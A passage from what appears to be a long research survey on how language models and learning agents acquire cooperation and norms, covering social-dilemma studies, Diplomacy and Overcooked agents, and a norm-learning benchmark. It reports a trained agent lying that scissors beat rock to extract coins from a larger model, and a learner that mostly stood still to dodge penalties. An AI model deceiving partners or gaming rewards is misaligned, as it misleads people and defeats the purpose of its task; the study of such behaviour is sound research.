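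Models may also recognise a standard game and repeat a strategy they have read about. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a simulation in which agents share a renewable resource but never see a payoff table. They have to infer from experience how harvesting and punishing affect their payoffs. Models still differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation, so these differences are unlikely to come only from remembering textbook games.

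### Observers who punish every unequal split

In *Outraged AI*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied third-party punishment, in which an observer with no stake in a dispute can give up something to punish a wrong. The study included 4,068 model agents and 1,159 adults, who made 796,100 decisions in total. In each trial, two players had jointly earned 30 points and one divided them, with splits from 15–15 to 20–10. An observer with 10 points could then wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up an amount the computer set, between 0 and 9 points.

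The agents ran on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each agent's prompt contained a real participant's profile, including age, gender and scores for traits such as sensitivity to injustice.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed high, so a divider who kept two points more than the partner was nearly as likely to lose everything as one who kept ten more. The models were also less sensitive to the price, and GPT-3.5 punished more as it rose. The two reasoning models behaved more like people.

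The models thus treated equal and unequal splits differently but responded in almost the same way to small and large unfairness. The fact that the price did not affect them is less informative, because points were worth nothing to a model, whereas each was worth a hundredth of a yuan to a human participant.

Wu and colleagues also asked models and people to report their feelings before each decision. In a second study, they found that this question itself increased punishment, and did so more in three of the four models than in people, so it accounts for some of the original difference between models and people. They conclude that something like emotion guides the models' choices and that the models have not merely inherited a pattern from their training text. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because in ordinary writing someone who has just declared strong outrage is more likely to do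 something harsh next, and a pure predictor would learn to continue the text that way.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the public goods game, where a version of DeepSeek-V3 gave about 20 rewards for every punishment. The observers could not reward anyone, which may explain part of the contrast. Still, the models were lenient with low contributors but severe about a two-point difference, so they seem to be responding largely to how the game presents the choice.

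### Cooperation before and after post-training

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoopShift*, looked for the stage of training at which cooperation changes. They compared three versions from each of seven families of open models: the base model, one also trained to reproduce demonstrations, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

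The table shows how average cooperation across the six two-action games changed when the models could see more past rounds. The last column gives contributions in the public goods game with 40 visible rounds, first when a player got back 80% of what it contributed and then when it got back 40%.

| Version | Change with longer history | Families where cooperation fell | Public goods contributions |
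|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 | 60%, then 57% |
| After demonstrations | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 | 43%, then 34% |
| After preferences or rewards | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 | 42%, then 31% |

Liu and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop in which a model that stops cooperating after a defection gives its partner a reason to stop too, and neither may be quick to resume. A longer record would also keep old defections visible.

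About 70% of the extra decline had already appeared after training on demonstrations. That training is still prediction, so rewards cannot have directly caused that part of the decline. They could have caused it indirectly if other models trained on rewards wrote some of the demonstrations. With only seven model families, the size of the effect is quite uncertain, but it suggests that post-training changes how models respond to a shared history. Post-training also made models worse at predicting people in repeated games.

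Base models may cooperate at steady rates partly because they fail to follow the game, so their cooperation is not clear evidence that the original training text made them more cooperative. In a game where players could give something up to benefit two others, base models cooperated 53% to 54% of the time, whether the total benefit was 2.4 times what the player gave up or only 1.1 times. A model that chose at random would cooperate half the time, whatever the payoffs and however much history it was given. In two other games, base models cooperated 70% to 87% of the time, so they weren't simply guessing.

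The study also shows that a single decision can be a misleading measure of how much a model cooperates. In a public goods game played once, models with preference or reward training cooperated almost 9 percentage points more than those trained only on demonstrations, but over repeated rounds they cooperated about 1 point less, although results varied a great deal between model families.

### Learning from points alone

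Finding out what models learn from payoffs requires training them on the games themselves. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several families of open models on three two-player dilemmas. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they disguised by calling the moves A and B.

Another, Trust-and-Split, gives players a reason to talk. In each round, both players privately draw rock, paper or scissors. They then divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. They exchange messages before claiming coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their claims. Both players then see each other's hands and claims.

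If both players always claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins, the average is 50, and both benefit over time because each sometimes has the winning hand.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent learned to raise its own reward while playing against a copy of itself, and all the models became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they started partly cooperative and drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then claimed every coin.

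The way these agents learn helps explain the result. An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. If the partner doesn't yet retaliate reliably, defecting brings more reward, so the learner defects more often, and its partner learns to do the same. Once both defect, an agent that returns to cooperation on its own only loses points. Here interaction removed cooperation that the models had learned in earlier training, which is evidence against any simple claim that learners become moral by dealing with others.

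### A learning rule that returns good for good

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which some of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent could expect on average from that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage for the agent. The modified method also considers the partner's advantage and the agent's own recent fortunes. Leaving out some scaling and discounting, the weight on an action is

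own advantage now + (partner's advantage now × sum of own past advantages).

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent has done well so far and its past advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + (1 × 2) = 1, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate in such situations. If it has done badly and they add up to −2, the weight is −1 + (1 × −2) = −3, and it becomes less likely to cooperate.

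The agent still aims to increase its own long-run earnings, so this is not a moral reward. The extra term comes from a mathematical model of a partner who responds to incentives. But the designers supplied that model, and training requires access to the partner's advantage values, which people never have when they deal with one another. The agents therefore had more help in learning to reciprocate than interaction alone would provide.

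The table gives average scores per round in Trust-and-Split. Each agent in the second row was trained on the sum of both players' rewards, so it had no reason to compete.

| Agent | Score with its own kind | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on joint reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

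Agents trained on joint reward did best when playing with each other but were easy to exploit. Those trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much harder to exploit.

The researchers also trained an ordinary learner against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the learner began to profit after about 50 training steps. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner could not profit this way and learned to cooperate.

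The same learning rule produced either cheating or cooperation, depending on whom the model faced. Anyone who hopes interaction will teach morality must therefore also explain how the first reciprocators arise. Even the modified method was not fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down into malformed text.

### One reward for a whole team

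Designers can also remove the conflict of interest. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight as specialists. Every agent received credit for the team's total reward across 147 kinds of task. During training, the share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

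The researchers then tested whether this attitude carried over to social dilemmas outside the training. In a public goods game without punishment, contributions peaked at 81% of the agents' tokens halfway through training, fell to 31%, and recovered to just over 50%, about their level at the first test. With punishment, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

In another test, a stag hunt, each of eight agents could take 4 tokens for certain or join a hunt that succeeded only if at least six joined. The share that joined fell from 98% to 56% as the agents became less willing to rely on others. In their reasoning, they mentioned the safety of the guaranteed tokens more often but didn't become more openly selfish.

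During training, these agents shared a goal, like the players in a signalling game. A teammate could waste everyone's time but could not profit by cheating, so the agents had little chance to learn whom to trust. This may be why their helpfulness did not lead to steady cooperation with partners whose interests differed. The explanation is uncertain because Zarov and colleagues had no comparison model trained alone on the same tasks. Contributions under punishment were already high at the first test, so later training did not cause them.

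### Rewards that designers call moral

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) added moral rewards directly, as others had done with inequity-averse learners. They trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one of four rewards.

| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Game | The agent's own points |
| Deontological | A penalty for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated |
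| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Mixed | The agent's own points, with the deontological penalty |

The two purely moral rewards encourage different behaviour. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating raises the joint total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. A utilitarian agent should therefore always cooperate, even with a partner who keeps exploiting it. The deontological reward penalises only betrayal, so the agent can retaliate without penalty. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned from the game reward.

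Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four other games with simple payoff tables. The norm against defecting on a cooperator carried over. The utilitarian agent also kept cooperating, even where cooperation lowered the joint payoff. It had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to raise the joint payoff. Its training could not distinguish these two goals, because cooperating always raises the joint payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

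The model also behaved differently when the researchers swapped the meanings of the move labels used in training, so part of what it had learned was a preference for a label. *MoralReason* (2025) adds that the training and test games are so similar that success on the test games is weak evidence of generalisation. This criticism seems fair, since all the games give two players a small table of payoffs. Situations such as lending money or keeping a secret would be a harder test.

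The deontological reward comes closest to a category of betrayal, because whether it penalizes a defection depends on what the partner has done. But the designers wrote that distinction into the reward, as they did in the rules for reputation. The penalty also depends only on the partner's latest move, so a swindler who cooperated once would be protected for the next round, and a faithful partner who defected once would lose protection.

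### A partner who never hits back

When partners retaliate, self-interest and morality often lead to the same behaviour. They lead to different behaviour when a partner cooperates whatever the agent does. An agent with a category of exploitation would have a reason not to defect against such a partner, but an agent that had only learned which actions earn the most reward would not.

Piche's agents did take advantage of such partners. In the third game, where two players divide hats, books and balls, agents trained with Advantage Alignment scored 134 points against an unconditional cooperator's 103. In Trust-and-Split, they scored 45 against agents trained on joint reward, which scored 37, though this gap is small compared with the variation between runs. The agents treated these partners better than a greedy agent would, but not as well as the partners treated them. The partners had done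 nothing to deserve worse treatment, although taking a larger share from someone who doesn't object could be seen as only hard bargaining. Such agents have learned to track how a partner responds.

Retaliation is also impossible in a final round. Liu and colleagues gave all three versions of their models the same scripted histories of a public goods game and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. Withholding always earns more in a last round, yet cooperation averaged 74% in rounds described as the last and 73% in the others. So expecting something in return was not, on average, why the models contributed.

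In a related test, Liu and colleagues compared how models played with and without seeing records of real games among the models. Seeing the record lowered last-round contributions by 16 percentage points in models trained on demonstrations and by 12 points in those with further training. The record could not change which move was more profitable, so the models may have been reacting to how the others had behaved, as the last of the four tests requires. They may instead have been copying the low contributions they saw. The averages are also weak evidence because the effect varied so much between model families. Interaction is unlikely to have produced the effect, because these models had not learned by earning points against partners.

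## Diplomacy and Overcooked: imitators, self-taught players and mixtures of the two

Language models start from human text, so we can't easily tell how they would play if they had learned only from their partners. Diplomacy and Overcooked allow a cleaner comparison because, between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained some players of these games on records of human games, some without any human data, and some with a combination of the two methods.

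In imitation learning, a network learns to predict what people did next in recorded games, and then plays the moves it predicts, so it is a pure predictor used as a player. In self-play, an agent starts with more or less random moves and learns by reinforcement, with copies of itself as partners and opponents.

### Alliances without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. Each starts with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres and wins by controlling 18. All units are equally strong, so a unit can take a defended province only with support from another unit, which may belong to a different player. Everyone writes their orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design forces players to form alliances, since nobody can win without help.

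Diplomacy players normally negotiate between turns, but the researchers used a version without messages, called no-press Diplomacy. Players can then propose an alliance only through their moves, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) call the game "a mix of teamwork and betrayal". They trained an imitator, DipNet, on more than 150,000 human games.

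If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. A player with 16 centres against two players with 9 each gets 256/418, or 61%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without data from human games. On each turn, one network proposes promising orders for every player and another estimates the value of the positions that would follow. The program then searches for a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It plays its own strategy from that set and adjusts both networks to fit the result.

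They first tried this on a two-player version, France against Austria, in which there is nobody to ally with. DORA played 26 games against top players, who could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Overall it averaged 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

With seven players, the results depended on who the other six were. The table shows the score of one player among six copies of another. SearchBot looked one turn ahead using networks trained on human games. The human-started agent began with similar networks, then improved through self-play.

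| One player | Six others | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DORA agents. They learned by the same method from different random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill could explain one of these low scores but not both. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play had probably settled on different conventions in each run, and that both sets differed from human conventions.

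Suppose two neighbours in Diplomacy want to take a province from a third player. Either can attack while the other supports, but if both attack they block each other, and if both support nothing moves. Either convention about who attacks works perfectly among players who share it, as in the signalling game with two states, but a newcomer who has learned the other convention fails every time.

DORA had learned to cooperate with copies of itself, so its low score among SearchBots doesn't show that it had learned nothing about cooperation. Against six DipNets it scored more than an equal share, so unfamiliar conventions didn't ruin its play against weaker opponents, though SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents.

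### A penalty for straying from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined self-play with imitation. Their agent, Diplodocus, values a strategy at

expected score − *λ* × distance from the imitator.

The distance is zero if the strategy gives every move the same probability as an imitator trained on human games. It grows as the strategy favours moves to which the imitator gives a low probability. The number *λ* sets how much weight the distance gets. If *λ* is very large, the agent copies people, and if it is zero, the agent only pursues its score.

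For example, suppose the imitator supports an ally 90% of the time and attacks it the other 10%, and attacking would raise the expected score by 2 percentage points. The best strategy multiplies the imitator's odds of attacking by exp(0.02/*λ*). Shapira's team used the same kind of rule to describe post-training. With *λ* at 0.1, the agent attacks 12% of the time. At 0.01 it attacks 45% of the time, and at 0.001 almost always.

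During training, Diplodocus treated the players as a mixture of types, some tied closely to human play and others less closely. The looser type had a *λ* of 0.01 in Diplodocus-High and 0.0001 in Diplodocus-Low. In actual games, after the first turn, both versions chose their own moves with a *λ* of 0.0001 but assumed that other players might stay closer to human play. By then the agent used the human records mainly to predict the other players, though the records had also shaped which moves it considered.

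The researchers entered four agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 players, human and artificial, who played at least five games, and it adjusts for the strength of their opponents.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play tied to human play | 27% | 1 |
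| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a looser tie for some players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against a fixed imitator | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% | 32 |

A person who averaged 25% over 13 games came second. Each agent played 50 games, which gives standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. DORA's deficit is much harder to explain by chance.

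No pure imitator took part. In a separate test among programs, an imitator scored 6%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. An imitator follows the local conventions but also copies people's blunders. This one also had an older network, so only part of the gap came from relying on imitation alone.

Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. One said that DORA did not seem to account for "vindictiveness". When playing as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another complained that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. One expert praised Diplodocus-High for letting weak allies survive when it could easily have taken their centres. Another said that Diplodocus-Low reassessed its alliances every turn and so sometimes undid its good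 work. These remarks are only suggestive, because the experts contradicted one another. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak.

### Cooking with strangers

In Overcooked, the players have no conflict of interest. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The difficulty is dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way.

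Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing and trained an imitator on the recordings. They then used reinforcement learning to train a "human-aware" agent with the imitator as its partner. In a study with 60 people and five kitchens, this agent scored higher than two kinds of self-taught agent in three kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the other two. In some cases, a person paired with the human-aware agent also scored higher than two people playing together.

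In the tests, the pure imitator played only with a simulated person, a second imitator trained on different records of human play. It tended to score higher than the self-taught agents but lower than the human-aware one. So knowing how people play was useful, but it was more useful to an agent that had also practised earning points with a simulated person.

The result with people is weaker than it first appears. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, some because they were broken and others because participants barely tried to cook and instead got in the agent's way to see what it would do. When they included those games, the lead over plain self-play narrowly missed statistical significance.

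The self-taught agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In another, a ring-shaped corridor, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the agents did less badly with them than with the simulated person, which couldn't learn.

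### Varied partners instead of human records

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, asked whether an agent could learn to be flexible without records of human play. They trained 32 agents by self-play and saved a copy of each at three stages of training: beginner, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 copies, which were frozen, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

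In a study with 114 people, the agent delivered more soup than agents trained by self-play, agents trained together in a group of 32, and a human-aware agent like Carroll's. People also preferred it to the others, although the preference over the human-aware agent was barely statistically significant. It used the two pots almost equally, as people do, even though its training included no examples of human play.

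Much of the benefit came from practising with unskilled partners. With a simulated person, the agent made 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 if its training partners had all been fully trained. With a partner that moved at random, it made 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0 if it had trained without unskilled partners. Its training had apparently prepared it for clumsy partners at least as much as for unfamiliar conventions.

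This counts against the view that an agent always needs human records to work with people. However, the human-aware agent that Strouse and colleagues' agent beat had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, and more records might have helped it. The researchers also used the simulated person, made from the other half of the records, to help choose which agents to test with people, so human data influenced the design of their agent even though it did not train on any.

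It also had no way to find out what a partner wanted beyond delivering soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained this way whose human partner preferred to cook with tomatoes. The agent ignored the tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends practice partners with varied preferences, including some that lower the score.

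### What later studies found

Clashing conventions did not cause all of the early failures. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, suspected that agents were failing because they met situations they had never practised, such as a plate left on an unusual counter. They collected situations from games between separately trained agents and had each agent start its practice games from those situations, still playing only with itself. The table shows the average scores in the three kitchens where agents had trouble playing with strangers.

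| Kitchen | With itself | With a stranger | With itself, after wider practice | With a stranger, after wider practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Wider practice closed much of the gap, although the agents had never trained with one another. Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where wider practice was not enough. In one, only one cook can see which soup to make. That cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, but pressing it loses points. Self-taught pairs avoided the penalty by inventing private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points together and −55 with strangers, who often delivered the wrong soup. Wider practice raised the score with strangers only to −17. Training with varied partners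 raised it to 46, but those agents scored only 64 with their own kind. The strangers in these tests were other agents, not people.

In 2019, Carroll's team suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supported this idea. Its agents trained only by self-play, but across a wide range of kitchens, and they cooperated well with people and unfamiliar agents in kitchens they had never seen.

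Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Agents that had trained in many kitchens still split into groups with different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring. An agent that practised with several of them scored higher with 73 people than agents trained by any other method in the comparison, including Strouse's. The two test kitchens were new to it, though most of its rivals had trained in them. People also rated it the most adaptable.

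During training, this agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. To do that well, it had to anticipate its partner, and removing the task lowered its scores with unfamiliar agents. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal activity roughly tracked how skilled they were. In one situation, it used the nearest pot if its partner was skilled but finished filling the other pot itself if the partner was not. Zhang and colleagues caution that it tracked general skill rather than what a particular partner intended.

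Two other studies from 2026 show that human teams don't all play in one fixed way. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), practice with varied, imperfect partners helped agents cook with 40 people, but mixed teams generally scored lower than pairs of agents, partly because the people differed in experience. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy, while people paired with an agent drifted towards delivering the dishes and left more of the onions to the agent. People therefore partly make up their conventions as they play, and these conventions change with the partner.

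### From conventions of play to moral categories

As the signalling games suggested, agents that learn only from one another can settle on a convention that people do not share. How much this matters for moral categories depends on how far they are arbitrary, like the choice between clockwise and anticlockwise.

In some respects they do. Most of the societies that Curry and colleagues studied approve of respecting prior possession, but people can disagree about what counts as taking possession, such as whether it's enough to see a fish first or you have to land it. A group of self-taught agents could settle on a rule that no human village has, and then treat an honest fisherman as a thief.

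Other features of morality look less arbitrary. In any group whose members defend themselves, a player who attacks everyone will soon have enemies. The remarks about DORA's attacks are surprising because self-play seems likely to teach at least this. One possible but untested explanation is that copies of DORA always look for their best next move and don't hold grudges, so DORA rarely or never met a grudge in training. If so, it learned what attacks lead to among players like itself, but not how people react to them.

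The games also lack much of what people judge morally. The cooks in Overcooked share every reward, so neither can cheat the other. Players in Diplomacy can turn on an ally, but everyone has agreed to rules that allow it, so it is doubtful that the ally has been wronged. Without messages, players cannot make explicit promises, and in anonymous games they cannot carry a reputation from one game to the next. Diplodocus had to predict when people would abandon an alliance, but it did not have to judge whether they had a good reason.

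An agent can learn from human records which convention its partners follow, and practice with varied partners can prepare it for several. Neither is enough when a convention is unfair, as some of the stable ones in the bargaining games were. An agent trained to maximize its own score alongside generous, fair and greedy partners would learn to get along with all of them by giving way to the greedy ones and taking more from the generous ones.

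## Newcomers who must work out a hidden norm

The Overcooked and Diplomacy agents did most of their learning before they met the people they would play with. But a new employee has to learn many of the local rules after arriving, because nobody has written them down. The newcomer can watch what others do, notice who gets scolded, or try something and see what happens. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this skill "normative competence" and defines it as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour, and adjust one's actions accordingly.

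Watching people doesn't always show whether they are following a rule. If all the regulars leave a café by the left door, there may be a rule against using the others, or the bus stop may be on the left. A newcomer can find out at once by leaving through a different door. A pure predictor can't try this itself, but it can learn from records of what happened when other people did.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

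The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn correlations but not causes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that this limit is less strict than it sounds. Their learner faced five variables with hidden causal links. On each of five turns, it could set one variable high or low and see how the others changed. Then it had to push one named variable as high as possible.

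The learner trained only by imitating records of an expert, which experimented on every variable in turn and then chose the best action. In the training records, variable D never affected variable E. In the tests, the strongest influence on E was either D or a variable that acted through D. The learner ran its experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward.

It could do this because it had learned a procedure from the records, which it then used to discover facts they did not contain. Performance fell sharply when the researchers let learners only observe the variables, and not experiment on them, in both training and testing. The learner also needed to see the procedure applied to many different cases. It did well on new causal structures after training on 1,277 of them, but poorly after training on 195.

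Explanations can help learners work out what the records leave unclear. In another task, the rewarded object always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Learners that were also trained to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and the same happened with colour and texture. A newcomer gets similar help from a scolding that comes with a reason. Chinchilla, a base language model, could also run simple experiments to find a kind of cause that was absent from the four worked examples it had read, but only if those examples included explanations or reasoning.

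Lampinen and colleagues did not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and a later experiment with people supports their caution. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), participants had to find out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine worked only when all the right objects were on it together. Of the people who chose their own tests, 69% identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but then saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded, perhaps because those results did not answer the questions they had in mind.

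The study tested language models only when they could choose their own tests, so it can't show whether watching instead would lower their performance as much. The best model, GPT-5, found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 harder trials, while 34 of 51 people did so.

Current models often fail to identify causes because they gather the wrong evidence. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a budget for experiments and traced 94.5% of their mistakes to the design of those experiments rather than to misreading the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when given well-controlled data, but when it designed its own experiments, it rarely changed one variable while holding the others fixed. Given a written five-step procedure, three models ran such controlled experiments for the first time and found the right causes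 in 40% to 87% of cases. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and was right every time.

### Fifty pointless rules

*NormGym* places a newcomer in a small world where it can learn a hidden norm by watching others or by experimenting, which may mean breaking it. The world is a grid laid out as one of ten places, such as a café or a bank. It contains 6 to 10 agents, and all except the newcomer follow a script. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and can finish both while ignoring the norm. Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red cross that everyone can see then appears on the offender for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for a violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

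There are 50 norms, and each episode uses one of them. They fall into four families.

- Access norms say where agents may go, for example that everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms say how or when agents may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms fix the shape of a queue, for example one step to the left of the counter and then straight back.
- Allocation norms share out doors, seats and space, sometimes by the colour of an agent's shirt.

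The hidden norms are all arbitrary, like the taboo on the harmless berry, so a model can't do well by remembering how people behave in cafés.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At every step, it acts and writes down what it thinks the norm is. At least one scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe sanctions. The newcomer then goes through six test episodes, three in the café and three in a place it has not seen, during which it can't revise its final belief. In every test episode, the shortest route breaks the norm. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the newcomer reached both goals without violating the norm.

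| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Best reinforcement learner | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
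| Best person for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The first four columns of scores are for the café. Four smaller open models never scored above 4% overall.

The models struggle mainly with finding the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule. The strongest models' scores fell only slightly in new places, so what they did learn transferred well. The comparison with people is less informative, because the table counts only the best of the roughly four people who tried each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, drawn from 25 of the 50. Their results show that people can solve most of the norms, but not that a typical person would outscore Claude Opus 5.

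The reinforcement learner trained from scratch on each norm separately for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, it finished nearly every task in the café but followed the norm in fewer than one episode in ten. With penalties, it chose to wait on 55% of steps, and in a fifth of episodes it only waited. Because standing still avoids most penalties, acting and facing the consequences had taught it mainly to avoid being penalised. The learner was fairly basic, and another design might do better. The foraging agents did learn their taboos from sanctions, though a berry's colour is easier to recognise than the shape of a queue.

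### What the models ignored

The researchers also tracked how the models' stated beliefs changed, using a second model to score each belief for accuracy. People who checked a sample agreed with about 70% of the scores. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned for it.

The newcomers learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must keep a distance from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without being sanctioned, but it changed its mind only when it was sanctioned for one of its own moves. Every real violation in this world is sanctioned immediately, so a single unsanctioned move would have been enough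 to refute the belief, unless the model thought that some violations went unpunished.

The set-up probably explains part of this. According to the appendix, the prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, and its memory marked the steps when it received them. Other agents' sanctions appeared only as red crosses in the picture, which a model could easily overlook. A fairer comparison would describe both kinds of sanction in the same way. Compliance is also weak evidence, because most of what an agent does fits many possible rules. People still used it, and reported relying mainly on watching others or on both kinds of evidence.

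Models also inferred rules that did not exist. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the norm. In one case, it correctly worked out the bend in the queue but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Such caution often does no harm in a café, but a newcomer who imagines many extra rules will also mistake acceptable behaviour for offences.

One test suggests that the best models do more than copy. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after each step. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. It seems to have done better than the models tested by Wynn and colleagues, which copied enforced and unenforced behaviour alike. In that study, newcomers joined a debating community where following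 the norm gave access to the members' shared reasoning, and even frontier models consistently failed to learn unfamiliar norms when they relied only on memory. But the test with the added habit used only norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, so it can't show how the model would treat a habit when it hadn't yet worked out the rule.

### Practising judgement and practising action

To see whether a model could get better at this with practice, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared four kinds of practice: reading a record of an episode and picking the norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mix of acting and judging.

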